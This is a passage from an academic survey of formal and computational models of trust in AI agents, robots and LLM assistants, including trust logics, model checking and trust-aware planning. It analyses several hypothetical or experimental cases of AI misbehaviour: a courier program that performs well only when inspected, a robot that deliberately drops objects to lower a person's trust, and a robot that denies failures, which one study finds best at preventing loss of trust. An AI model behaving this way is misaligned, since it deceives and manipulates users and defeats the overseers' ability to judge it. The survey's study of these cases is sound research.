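However, the logic cannot represent misplaced trust. Anything an agent knows is true, and so is anything that has a justification. If Alice trusts a service to choose the right audience, then the service does choose the right audience. Genco compares justifications to the evidence in a trial, which can point to the wrong person, but the logic's rules treat justifications as conclusive. To represent Alice's trust in a service that will choose the wrong audience, the logic would have to replace knowledge with belief and allow justifications for false claims.

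Genco also shows how Alice could establish that two services are equivalent. The first service produces one output with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4. The third service works in two stages. With probability 3/4, it moves to a state that leads to the first output a third of the time and the second output otherwise. With probability 1/4, it moves to a state that always leads to the second output. The third service therefore also produces the first output with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and the two services count as the same program under the logic.

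If Alice learned these probabilities by counting advertisements, the conclusion would be unreliable, because both services might send the political advertisement to a quarter of users but one might pick the activists and the other the novel readers. To rule this out, she would have to compare what the services send to the same users. The same caution applies to TPTND. A classifier can label the right proportion of photographs "wolf" but choose the wrong ones, and a tester who counted labels instead of correct answers would miss the error.

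### Trust that also fits what the user believes

Suppose that a program for identifying wolves has passed its tests. It labels two photographs "wolf", one of a wolf and one of a Siberian husky. A dog trainer and a person who knows little about dogs both know about the test results. The novice accepts both labels, but the trainer recognises the husky and rejects one of them. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, in *Prior to Trust*, use this case to distinguish two senses of trust in an AI system:

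- In the frequentist sense, a user trusts the system if she has evidence that its outputs match the behaviour she expects of it.
- In the Bayesian sense, she also requires the output to be compatible with her background beliefs, including those from her education, experience and moral principles.

The trainer trusts the program in the frequentist sense. She expects it to make some mistakes, and one mistake does not change her view of its overall performance. But she does not trust its label for this photograph in the Bayesian sense, and would not act on it.

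Suppose, for illustration, that the program labels 95 per cent of wolves and 10 per cent of huskies as wolves. The novice thinks either animal is equally likely, so after seeing the label she should put the probability of a wolf at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or 0.90. The trainer has looked at the photograph and starts at only 1 per cent, so the label raises her probability to about 9 per cent. Petrolo and colleagues suggest that the two users also assign different likelihoods to the data, but their different prior beliefs are enough to explain why they reach different conclusions.

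Trust in their Bayesian sense is stricter than Bayes' theorem requires. It presupposes trust in the frequentist sense, so background beliefs can only reduce trust, whereas in a Bayesian calculation they can also increase it. For example, if A knows that C's program comes from the same company as several excellent ones, A may reasonably use it after very few tests. The definition also makes trust depend on whether an output is compatible with the user's beliefs, when it would be better to consider how far the output should change those beliefs. A program that finds tumours is most valuable when it finds one that the doctor did not expect, so a doctor who discarded every surprising result would lose much of the benefit.

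The two senses also differ in scope, since the test results concern the whole program and the trainer's objection concerns one label. Someone deciding whether to buy the program needs the first, while someone looking at a particular photograph needs both.

### Does opacity rule out trust?

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who disagree with Grodzinsky and colleagues, argue that a user can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process if the process is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from technical checks, past successes and expert judgement, and the user does not have to follow the steps herself. People judge medicines in much the same way, and took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

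Trust arguably even needs some opacity, because if A could see exactly what C was going to do, A would have no need to trust C. Durante held that if a system were fully predictable, we could rely on it but would not be trusting it. In Taddeo and Primiero's logic, only unverified content requires trust.

The main difficulty for reliabilism is that a process is reliable only under certain conditions, and the truster may not know what they are. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, and it learned to detect snow. On similar photographs, it would build up a record of correct answers that supported trusting it, but it would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. A person who could see which part of the picture the classifier was using would notice the problem at once.

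Opacity therefore does little harm when the truster will use a program much as the testers did, but it can do a good deal of harm when conditions change. Other objections to opaque systems are unrelated to reliability. An applicant rejected by the CV program may want to know the reason so that she can contest it, and even a sound certificate about frequencies would not provide one.

The truster may need to know only a little about how a program works to extend a test result to new conditions. Humphreys's definition counts a process as opaque until the agent knows every relevant element, but the user of the wolf classifier only had to learn about the snow. Similarly, A does not need to read C's whole program. If an auditor confirmed that the program receives no information about when inspections take place, A could rule out that C was behaving well only for the inspector, even if the rest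 of the program stayed secret.

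## Can trust be checked against what an agent is able to do?

Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024) argue in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* that a truster should consider what the trustee can and will do now, as well as what it did before. In their example, a delivery van with a perfect record may start the day with an almost empty battery. To make this check, the truster needs a model of the system that describes its possible states, the actions open to each agent and the effects of those actions. A model checker can then determine whether the trustee is able to bring about the desired result.

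### A game with goals and intentions

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) develops a framework for modelling degrees of trust. It starts from a stochastic multiplayer game, in which every agent chooses an action in each state and the combined choice determines the probability of each possible next state. Each agent also has a set of goals and one current intention, which is a rule for choosing actions that the agent follows until it adopts another. Agents observe only part of the state and normally cannot see one another's goals and intentions.

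In the main example, Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. Alice can withhold her money or invest it with Bob, who then turns the 15 dollars into 40. Bob can share the money, leaving each of them with 20, or keep everything. If both care only about money, Bob will keep everything, so Alice should withhold hers.

Huang and colleagues add goals. Alice is either active, and invests with probability 0.9, or passive, and invests with probability 0.3. Bob is either an investor, who wants a long relationship with Alice, or an opportunist, who always keeps the money. If Bob is an investor, he shares the money when he believes the probability that Alice is active is above 0.7.

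Bob cannot see Alice's goal, but he can learn about it from what she does. He starts with a probability of 2/3 that she is active. If she invests, Bayes' theorem raises this to

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7.

Since 6/7 is above 0.7 and 2/3 is below it, an investor shares only because Alice's decision to invest has changed his mind about her.

### Competence and disposition

The framework's logic, PRTL\* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), has operators for belief and for two kinds of trust, which correspond to Castelfranchi and Falcone's beliefs about ability and willingness. To calculate either kind, we consider every history that fits what the truster has observed, find the trustee's probability of success in each, and average these using the truster's beliefs as weights. When the question is whether trust reaches some minimum degree, the two kinds differ as follows:

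- For competence trust, we assume that the trustee adopts the best intention open to it.
- For disposition trust, we assume that it adopts the worst intention that it might really adopt, given how it makes decisions.

Suppose that Alice is active and has invested, and thinks that Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. Her trust in him to share is:

| Bob's goal | Alice's belief | Success with the best intention open to him | Success with the worst he might adopt |
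|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Alice's trust** | | **1 (competence)** | **1/2 (disposition)** |

Alice is certain that Bob can share, but her disposition trust that he will is only 1/2. Her belief that he will share is lower still, at 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, because she thinks that even an investor shares only three times in four. Her disposition trust is higher because its definition uses Bob's real decision rule, which Alice cannot see.

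Huang and colleagues recognise this difficulty and describe an alternative that uses Alice's own expectations about Bob's intentions. Her disposition trust would then also be 3/8. This definition seems better, at least for making decisions. By investing, Alice risks 10 dollars to gain 10, so she needs the probability of a gain to be above 1/2. At 3/8, she would expect to end up with only 7.50 dollars, so she should withhold.

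Weighting an agent's possible intentions by their probabilities also avoids a problem with taking the worst case. If an investor shared the money 99 times in 100, the worst-case rule would still reduce Alice's disposition trust to zero, because he might adopt the intention of keeping it. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give each agent only one or a few possible intentions in any situation, but weighting them would be simpler.

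The logic can also describe how trust changes over time and what agents think about one another's trust. In one formula, Bob believes, with probability at least 0.7, that Alice trusts him to share to a degree of at least 0.5. Another operator, for weak dependence, compares what Alice expects from Bob with the best she could achieve by changing her own intention.

This kind of model suits the courier, C, that may be punctual only under inspection. Suppose A thinks C is equally likely to be conscientious, delivering 95 per cent of its boxes on time every week, or to deliver 95 per cent on time in inspected weeks and 60 per cent in others. A cannot distinguish these possibilities by observing deliveries in inspected weeks, but four punctual deliveries in a row in uninspected weeks would raise the probability that C is conscientious from 0.5 to 0.86. A can therefore use the model to decide which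 deliveries to observe, provided that the model accounts for inspection.

### What can a computer check?

No algorithm can answer every question that PRTL\* can express, even if the questions concern only one agent's beliefs. Huang and colleagues prove this using probabilistic automata, machines that move at random between states as they read a string of symbols. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can always tell whether there is a string that such a machine accepts with at least a given probability. An agent's beliefs change with each observation much as the machine's probabilities change with each symbol, so an algorithm that worked for all of PRTL\* would also solve this problem. No algorithm can derive agents' intentions from rules like Bob's in every case, either.

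Three restricted versions of the logic are decidable:

| Questions allowed | Main restrictions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What holds within a fixed number of steps | Fixed depth of beliefs about beliefs | PSPACE-hard, solvable in exponential time |
| What always holds, or holds until something else does | One agent's beliefs, no beliefs about beliefs, no rules like Bob's | PSPACE-complete |
| Whether an agent will eventually be certain of something | The thing must stay true once it is true | Polynomial time |

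The second version also requires the agent's degrees of belief to be stable in a technical sense, which rules out the cases that make the general problem undecidable. In the third, A could check whether, each time C delivers a box, A is at least 95 per cent likely to eventually become certain that it has arrived. This check takes only polynomial time, which surprised Huang and colleagues, but the third version covers very few of the questions a truster might have. They think the first version is the most practical basis for a tool, and they leave building one to future work.

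### Actual trust

Akintunde and colleagues do without probabilities. They define "actual trust" using alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what a group of agents can achieve whatever everyone else does. Agent i trusts a group to bring about φ if, in every state that i cannot distinguish from the actual one,

- the group has a joint action that makes φ true in the next state, whatever the other agents do, and
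- φ is among the intentions that all the members share.

Each agent announces its intentions publicly, and they stay the same in every state.

An agent can trust a group without trusting a larger group that contains it. For example, A may trust a dispatcher and a driver to deliver a box on time, but not trust them together with a rival who intends the box to be late. A larger group can always do at least as much as a smaller one within it, so this result depends on the second condition, which concerns intentions. The version of the definition in the extended abstract *Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) is too weak here because it requires only that the set of matching shared intentions be consistent. An empty set is consistent, so A could trust a group in which nobody intends the delivery.

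Akintunde and colleagues use the bit transmission problem as their example. A sender has to get a 0 or a 1 to a receiver over an unreliable channel and receive an acknowledgement. If the channel blocks every acknowledgement, the receiver cannot succeed, and the sender should not trust it, however many messages got through earlier. They also conclude that with a working channel the sender trusts the receiver from the start, which seems to conflict with their definition. Before any acknowledgement, the sender cannot tell whether the bit has arrived, and a receiver that does not have the bit cannot acknowledge it in the next step. The sender should therefore withhold trust until it knows the receiver has the bit, or the definition should allow the receiver more than one step. They plan to extend the definition to strategies with several steps.

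### Having a winning strategy without knowing it

Suppose that the clinic has two doors and only one is open today. C has time to try one door before noon, and neither A nor C knows which to choose:

```
                      go north ---> delivered
  North door open --<
        :             go south ---> late
        :
        :  (C cannot tell these two states apart)
        :
        :             go north ---> late
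  South door open --<
                      go south ---> delivered
```

In each state, C has an action that delivers the box. If C intends to deliver it, both conditions for actual trust hold, so A trusts C. But no single action works in both states, and C doesn't know which state it is in, so it has to guess. If the two states are equally likely, C will fail half the time.

Akintunde and colleagues note that in their definition an agent knows only that a strategy is available, not which one it is. A's ignorance would be harmless if C could see from the road which door was open. The problem is that C doesn't know either. The definition leaves this out, although they describe trust informally as requiring that the trustee have the knowledge to do the task. A better condition would be that, in every state A considers possible, C has one action that succeeds in all the states C cannot tell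 apart from that state. A could meet this condition by ringing the clinic and telling C which door to use.

*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) covers both objective and subjective ability. An agent has objective ability if it has a strategy that succeeds from the actual state, and subjective ability if the same strategy succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. C has only objective ability.

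The difference affects how hard trust is to check. Akintunde and colleagues suggest using MCMAS, an existing model checker, and cite a fairly encouraging complexity result for their version of ATL. But that result measures difficulty relative to the size of a full list of the system's states, and as He and colleagues point out, tools like MCMAS take a compact description instead. In such a description, thirty yes-or-no variables can represent more than a billion states.

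With compact descriptions, checking whether an agent has objective ability to achieve something in one step is in PSPACE. Checking subjective ability is complete for P^NEXP, the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could consult a solver for problems that may take exponential time even with perfect guessing. Checking that C knows what to do is therefore probably much harder in the worst case than checking that it has some winning move, although both checks are trivial for a clinic with two doors.

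### Adding detail in Event-B

It is hard to write a correct model of a whole delivery network in one attempt. Event-B is a design method in which the modeller starts with a rough model and adds detail in steps called refinements. A set of tools called Rodin generates the statements that need proof at each step, and can prove many of them automatically. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, model trust at three levels:

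1. Ability: which groups can do which tasks.
2. Knowledge: whose abilities each truster knows.
3. Commitment: whether a group is committed to doing the task for the truster.

The model includes a list of who trusts whom with what. An event named "trust" can add an entry to this list only when certain conditions, called guards, are met.

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah want to ensure, among other properties, that every truster always has someone to trust with each task. The first model states this as a property that there is a non-empty group of trustees for every truster and every task. A guard on the event requires the group to be non-empty, and Rodin proves automatically that the event preserves the property.

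The property is much more specific in the final model, which requires that for every truster and task there is a non-empty group that can do the task, is committed to doing it for the truster, and is trusted by the truster to do it. The truster must also know the group's abilities. The event gets two more guards, one for knowledge and one for commitment, and Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah report that some proofs fail without them.

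With refinement, A cannot come to trust a courier in the detailed model that the first model would have ruled out, because the detailed property implies the rough one and the new guards only narrow the conditions for trust. When a proof fails, the designer also learns, before anyone has built the system, that a condition is missing.

However, a proof covers only the formula that the designer wrote. The rough property does not require the group to be able to do the task, so it is true whenever there is a trustee, even one that can do nothing. The final model has a worse problem, because it records commitments only for entries already on the list of trust, but the new guard requires a commitment before the event can add an entry. As written, the event can never add anything new. Recording commitments separately from trust would fix this.

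### Where does the model come from?

Even a correct proof about a well-written model may not hold for the real system. Suppose that C's van has enough charge for 30 kilometres and the clinic is 25 kilometres away. A model checker would find that C can get there. But if cold weather, which the model leaves out, cuts the range by a fifth, the van will stop after 24 kilometres.

A also needs a way to obtain a model. If C's owners published a description of their secret program, A would have to trust that the description was accurate or test the program like any other black box. Intentions are even harder to verify, because actual trust takes them from public announcements, and a courier that neglects hospital boxes when nobody is checking would announce the same intentions as an honest one. The definition also keeps intentions the same in every state, so unlike the framework of Huang and colleagues,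 it cannot represent a courier whose intentions depend on the inspector.

Akintunde and colleagues would reply, correctly, that a record cannot cover new situations. If C's van has never set out with a tenth of its charge, A has no deliveries of that kind to count, but may still be able to calculate how far the van will go. However, the modeller is also most likely to leave something out when the situation is new. A does better using both the record and the model. Past deliveries can supply the van's range in cold weather, and an unexpected failure is a sign that the model is wrong. Akintunde and colleagues suggest using past performance to narrow down the candidates before checking what each can do.

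They are less convincing when they claim that checking ability is less biased than judging by past behaviour. They cite research to support moving beyond past interactions, in which people trusted robots too much in emergencies, even after seeing them malfunction. But those people would have been safer if they had paid attention to the robots' earlier malfunctions.

Recent work has mostly extended general methods for checking what agents can do, without defining trust. *I Would If I Could* (2026) presents a logic in which the actions available to an agent can change, as when a van loses its refrigeration on the way. *ATL*AS* (2025) introduces a tool for checking what agents can achieve over both finite and infinite sequences of steps. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) applies a probabilistic version of ATL to rockets, which engineers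 can model in detail because they understand the physics well.

A courier's secret scheduling program is a much less promising subject, but A does not have to model all of C. The van's range, the distance to the clinic and the clinic's opening hours are easy to find out, and are sometimes enough to prove that C will fail. For example, if the van cannot cover 25 kilometres even in good weather, A should not hand over the box, whatever C's record or intentions.

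## How is trust between people and machines modelled?

A program such as A trusts by whatever rule its designer gave it, but a nurse deciding whether a robot may carry blood samples has no rule that anyone can read. A model of her trust therefore has to describe how she does trust as well as how she should. The robot may also need a model of the nurse, to predict when she will take over or to decide how far to trust her. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, call a robot's trust in others "artificial trust" and its estimate of their trust in it "natural trust". They searched 1,916 papers from 2013 to 2023 and found 101 that had a mathematical model of either kind and an experiment to test it.

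### Trusting a system to keep a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in an AI system relative to a contract, a stated behaviour that a person expects of the system, such as "classifies scans correctly" or "does not discriminate by race". The system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system with the contract if she believes that it is trustworthy in this sense and accepts being vulnerable to what it does, which requires her to recognise a risk.

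Specifying the contract matters because a system can meet one contract and fail another. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of scans from one clinic and 10 per cent from another, and is right half the time overall, no better than a coin toss. Nobody should trust it to be right in general, but a doctor who knows the pattern can trust it with scans from the first clinic.

The vulnerability condition is hard to apply to people who cannot choose whether a machine assesses them. A loan officer who uses a credit-scoring program accepts the risk of a bad loan. The applicant also bears a risk, but Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) point out in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* that people in her position generally cannot decline to be scored. She may think the program is fair, but she has not accepted the risk, so it is unclear whether she can trust the program under this definition.

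Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A user's trust is warranted if someone could in theory change it by making the system better or worse at keeping the contract. Suppose instead that she trusts a program because it has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good programs may go together because rich developers can produce both, but she would trust the program just as much if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the program is excellent.

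Warranted trust can have two kinds of cause:

- Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. The person understands how it reaches its results, and this matches her idea of how one ought to reach them.
- Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when she sees its test results or hears an expert's verdict.

A simple decision tree may give a layperson no intrinsic trust, because she can follow every step without knowing whether the steps are sensible. Extrinsic trust depends on the tests resembling later use, so testing a courier only in weeks when the work is inspected is a poor guide to how the courier will perform in uninspected weeks.

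Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a person's trust in a system is warranted. An experimenter measures the person's trust, makes the system more or less trustworthy (for example, by secretly replacing it with an oracle or by handicapping it), and measures the trust again. The more the person's trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

An experimenter can handicap a system and see whether a user's trust in it changes. This test works well if she learns from the system's behaviour as she uses it, but it can mislead if her trust comes from an audit. Handicapping the system after the audit won't change her trust, even though she would not have trusted it if it had failed the audit. The experimenter should therefore handicap the system before the audit.

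A large change also doesn't mean the level of trust is right. Suppose a user expects 60 per cent accuracy from a system that is 95 per cent accurate, and would have expected 50 per cent if the system's accuracy had been 70 per cent. Her trust is warranted because it responds to the system's trustworthiness, but it is much too low. Jacovi and colleagues mention "calibrated" as another name for warranted trust, but calibration, or appropriate trust, depends on whether the level is right.

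### Trust in both directions

Appropriate trust is the subject of a formalisation from Delft. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, define the trust of x in y as

T(x, y) = Bₓ(TWᵧ(x)),

where TWᵧ(x) is how trustworthy y is towards x, and Bₓ is x's belief about it. Trustworthiness has three parts, which they take from a well-known model of trust in organisations. Ability is skill at the task, benevolence is goodwill towards the truster, and integrity is keeping to principles the truster accepts. Goodwill can differ from one truster to the next, which is why x appears inside the brackets.

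One example is a car that either a person or a software agent can drive. The person normally drives, following the agent's instructions, and the agent takes over when it detects danger. To know when to take over, the agent needs a belief about the person's trustworthiness, including whether she will brake when it tells her to. That depends partly on whether she trusts the agent, so the agent also needs a belief about her belief about its own trustworthiness. With a for the agent and h for the human, this second belief is Bₐ(Bₕ(TWₐ(h))).

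Mutual trust is appropriate when each party's trust in the other equals the other's trustworthiness: T(a, h) = TWₕ(a) and T(h, a) = TWₐ(h). Centeio Jorge and colleagues admit that it is hard to define a level of belief, and harder to measure whether it equals a level of trustworthiness. One workable reading is that if the driver would follow 80 per cent of the agent's instructions, the agent should expect her to follow 80 per cent.

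They compute trustworthiness as a weighted sum of its three parts, which can hide a weak part just as Castelfranchi and Falcone's product can. A later chapter, *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024), lets the weights vary with the task and the team. Integrity might matter a lot in search and rescue and very little on an assembly line.

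The 2021 paper's test for excessive trust contains a slip. It compares the agent's belief about its own trustworthiness with its belief about the human's, so a car that believed it was the better driver would count as trusting the human too much. The 2024 chapter more sensibly compares the human's belief about the agent's trustworthiness with the agent's belief about its own, but still labels the result as the agent's trust in the human. This comparison detects misplaced trust only if the agent is right about its own abilities.

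### Inferring what a person is like

The agent cannot observe a person's ability or integrity directly. The 2024 chapter uses two terms from earlier work, *krypta* for a person's hidden qualities and *manifesta* for the visible signs of them. In the car, the signs of ability include speed, braking and distance from other vehicles. Repeatedly ignoring instructions on the panel is a sign that the driver is unwilling.

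Bayes' theorem can take the agent from signs to qualities. Suppose that 70 per cent of drivers are careful, that careful drivers brake late at 5 per cent of junctions, and that careless ones do so at 25 per cent. A new driver brakes late at two of her first four junctions. The two hypotheses have weights of

- careful: 0.7 × 0.05² × 0.95² = 0.0016
- careless: 0.3 × 0.25² × 0.75² = 0.0105

so the probability that she is careful falls from 70 to 13 per cent.

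Estimating a person's trustworthiness from their behaviour is harder when one action could reflect several qualities. A driver who ignores a car's instruction may be careless, may not have noticed it, or may think the car is wrong. In the last case, the car might do better to explain its instructions than to take over the driving. As of 2024, Centeio Jorge and colleagues knew of no method for estimating trustworthiness in this way that had been successfully tested on people. *The ATTUNE model for Artificial Trust Towards Human Operators* (2024) notes that people judge their partners by combining what they see with what they already know, and applies the same principle to a robot.

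Even a crude estimate can help. In an example from Vinanzi and colleagues, a robot is setting a table with a person who keeps dropping dishes. The robot offers to carry the dishes and suggests that the person lay out the cutlery.

### Tracking trust from moment to moment

*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes OPTIMo, a system that can estimate every three seconds how far a person trusts a machine. In the study behind it, 21 people supervised a simulated drone that followed coastlines, roads and forest paths, and took over the steering when it strayed. They pressed buttons to report that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rated their trust at the end of each session.

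OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden number between 0 and 1. It predicts how the robot's performance will change this number, then corrects the prediction using what the person does. Each person gets their own version. For one participant, the expected change over three seconds was

−0.0089 + 0.0153p + 0.0029(p − p′),

where p is the robot's performance (1 if it worked properly throughout, 0 if it failed throughout) and p′ is its performance in the previous three seconds. Steady good work therefore raises trust by 0.0064 every three seconds. The first three seconds of a failure lower it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds by 0.0089. Half a minute of failure costs about 0.09, and the robot needs about 42 seconds of good work to win it back.

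A second formula gives the probability that the person takes over. For this participant, the probability that he would be steering was close to 1 if his trust was steady at 0.80 and close to 0 if it was steady at 0.87. Even at full trust, a sudden fall of 0.004 was enough for the model to predict that he would take over. When he takes over, OPTIMo gives more weight to the possibilities that his trust is below about 0.84 or has just dropped.

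Xu fitted OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and predicted their trust ratings in the other five. The typical error was 0.16 with updates every three seconds and 0.12 with one update per session. An older regression model, fitted to all participants together, had an error of 0.14, but it used performance data that a robot would not normally have while working. Its error was 0.32 when it was fitted to individuals without those data. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings of only a third of the participants, which is more than expected by chance but hard to interpret with five ratings each.

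Researchers have also used the beta model, which A used for couriers, to describe people's trust in robots. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model a person's trust over time by Bayesian inference from the robot's performance. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates the estimate at every step of a task, using a continuous score instead of a verdict of success or failure at the end. A used the formula as a rule for what to believe, whereas here it is a guess about what a person does believe. That guess is wrong if she reacts more strongly to failures than to successes.

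### Planning with a hidden state

Once a robot can estimate trust, it can take trust into account when it plans. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, do this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. In their task, a robot clears a table holding three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. As it reaches for each object, a person either lets it continue or picks up the object herself. The model consists of:

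- the visible state x, which is the set of objects left on the table
- the hidden state θ, which is the person's trust, from 1 to 7
- the robot's action aᴿ and the person's action aᴴ
- the probability π(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, θ) that the person acts in a given way at a given level of trust
- the probability p(θ′ | θ, e) that trust moves from θ to θ′ after the outcome e
- a reward for each outcome

The reward is 1 if the robot succeeds with a bottle, 2 with the can and 3 with the glass. If it fails, the reward is 0, −4 or −9 respectively. If the person steps in, the reward is 0. To maximise expected reward, she should let the robot take a bottle however little she trusts it, but the glass only if she thinks it more than 75 per cent likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues assume that people follow this rule with some randomness. In their model, someone who thinks success 60 per cent likely lets the robot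 take the glass 14 per cent of the time, and someone who thinks it 90 per cent likely does so 86 per cent of the time.

The robot keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to each level of trust. After each step, it updates the belief by

b′(θ′) ∝ Σ p(θ′ | θ, e) π(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, θ) b(θ),

where the sum is over the old levels θ.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that trust is either low or high with equal probability. The person lets the robot take the glass with probability 0.14 if her trust is low and 0.86 if it is high, and always lets it take a bottle. Each success turns low trust into high trust with probability 0.4, and stepping in leaves trust as it was. The robot reaches for the glass and she lets it. The probability that her trust was already high is

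0.5 × 0.86 / (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 0.86.

The robot succeeds, which raises this to 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 0.92. If she had stepped in, it would have fallen to 0.14.

The robot can now choose when to reach for the glass. It never drops anything in this example, so the only risk is that she stops it.

| Bottles moved first | Probability of high trust | Chance that she lets it take the glass | Expected reward from the glass |
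|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 2.35 |

The bottles give a total reward of 3 no matter when the robot moves them, so it should move them first to build trust. It may even be worth wasting time to build trust. If the bottles did not need moving and moving each one reduced the reward by 0.3 because of the delay, the robot should still move one, because that would raise the expected reward from the glass by 0.43. It should not move a second, which would add only 0.26.

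Chen and colleagues fitted their trust model to data from 222 people, then compared a robot that planned with the model to one that planned without it. The first moved the bottles first, while the second started with the glass. Among 201 people who watched videos online, those who saw the robot with the trust model stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. In the other experiment, 20 people worked with a real robot. When it used the trust model, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass. The robot with the trust model earned significantly more reward in both experiments.

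These results show that the order matters, but they provide much less evidence that tracking beliefs is useful. Neither robot ever failed, and a designer with no model of trust could have told the robot to start with the easy objects. A better test would compare the planner with that simple rule, using people whose initial trust varied widely.

### When less trust is better

Suppose the robot will drop the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try is then worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, and the robot does better if the person steps in. In the simplified example, there is an even chance that the person will let it try, so the expected loss is 3.90. If the robot first drops a bottle on purpose, and this turns high trust into low trust half the time, the chance falls to 0.32 and the expected loss to 2.50. The robot gives up a reward of 1 for the bottle but reduces its expected loss by 1.40.

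Chen and colleagues found the same behaviour in their full model after reducing the reward for bottles to 0.3 and allowing deliberate failures. The robot starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If she lets it continue, it drops bottles to lower her trust before it goes for the glass, and if she steps in, it has no need to. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The simulated people followed the fitted model. The robot always succeeded in the experiments with real people, so those experiments did not test whether a deliberate failure has the intended effect.

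The robot also had no better options, because it could not speak and had to reach for every object eventually. If it could have left the glass alone, or shown a sign that it drops most glasses, it would have had no reason to drop a bottle.

### Newer models and language-model assistants

More recent studies have looked at ways a machine can influence trust besides ordering its tasks. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) gave people a second task to handle while they either let a delivery robot run on its own or steered it themselves. After failures, the robot gave a short or a long explanation, apologised and promised to do better, or denied the failure. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, in which trust moves between a few hidden states depending on what the robot does. Long explanations were best at restoring trust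 after a failure, while denial was best at preventing its loss.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's facial and audio expressions repaired trust after errors on construction-style tasks but did not make up for poor performance. People became less willing to give the robot more work after as few as two errors. The paper suggests a robot should then switch automatically to checking its work or asking a person to confirm.

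Explanations have had mixed effects on trust in language models. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compared plans from a language model with plans from a conventional planning program. Trust in the conventional planner rose from 5.68 to 6.27 on a seven-point scale as people used it. Adding explanations to the language model's plans did not significantly change trust, and the paper concludes that correct plans may matter more. It also suggests that the explanations may have revealed the language model's limits. A measure of average trust would miss that benefit.

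*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested assistants that adapt to the user's trust, with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Both very low and very high trust led to more inappropriate reliance, which means rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. The assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance and made people's decisions more accurate. Making people pause before deciding also reduced excessive reliance.

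Whether an assistant should give a trusting user reasons to doubt its answers depends on how accurate it is, as the paper notes. Suppose that a user who would otherwise accept every answer is right 60 per cent of the time on her own, and that such reasons make her reject half of the assistant's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. Her accuracy rises from 70 to about 76 per cent if the assistant is right 70 per cent of the time, but falls from 95 to about 93 per cent if it is right 95 per cent of the time. An assistant that adapts to a user's trust therefore needs a good estimate of its own accuracy as well as of hers.

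These assistants only give advice. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observes that when an assistant can send emails and change files, the user has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the assistant should have acted at all. A user may trust an assistant completely to write an email and not at all to decide when to send it. Jacovi and colleagues could treat these as two contracts, but a planner that models trust as a single hidden number cannot represent the difference. Chen and colleagues list the single number among their model's limitations.

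### Questionnaires and behaviour can disagree

All of these models need a measure of trust to check against. Chen and colleagues used a standard questionnaire that asks people how predictable the robot is, how far they can count on it, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations, and how much they trust it overall. Guo and Yang complain that most researchers ask such questions only once, at the end of an experiment, and so miss how trust changes. But when Xu's participants had to report changes in trust every five to ten seconds, several found it hard not to press "trust gained" or "trust lost" by reflex.

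Researchers can also measure trust by watching whether people rely on the machine instead of asking them to rate their trust, but the two measures don't always change together. When Xu had people repeat the same flights, their ratings changed significantly, but they took over about as often as before. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people stepped in much less often with one robot than with the other, but their average ratings did not differ significantly.

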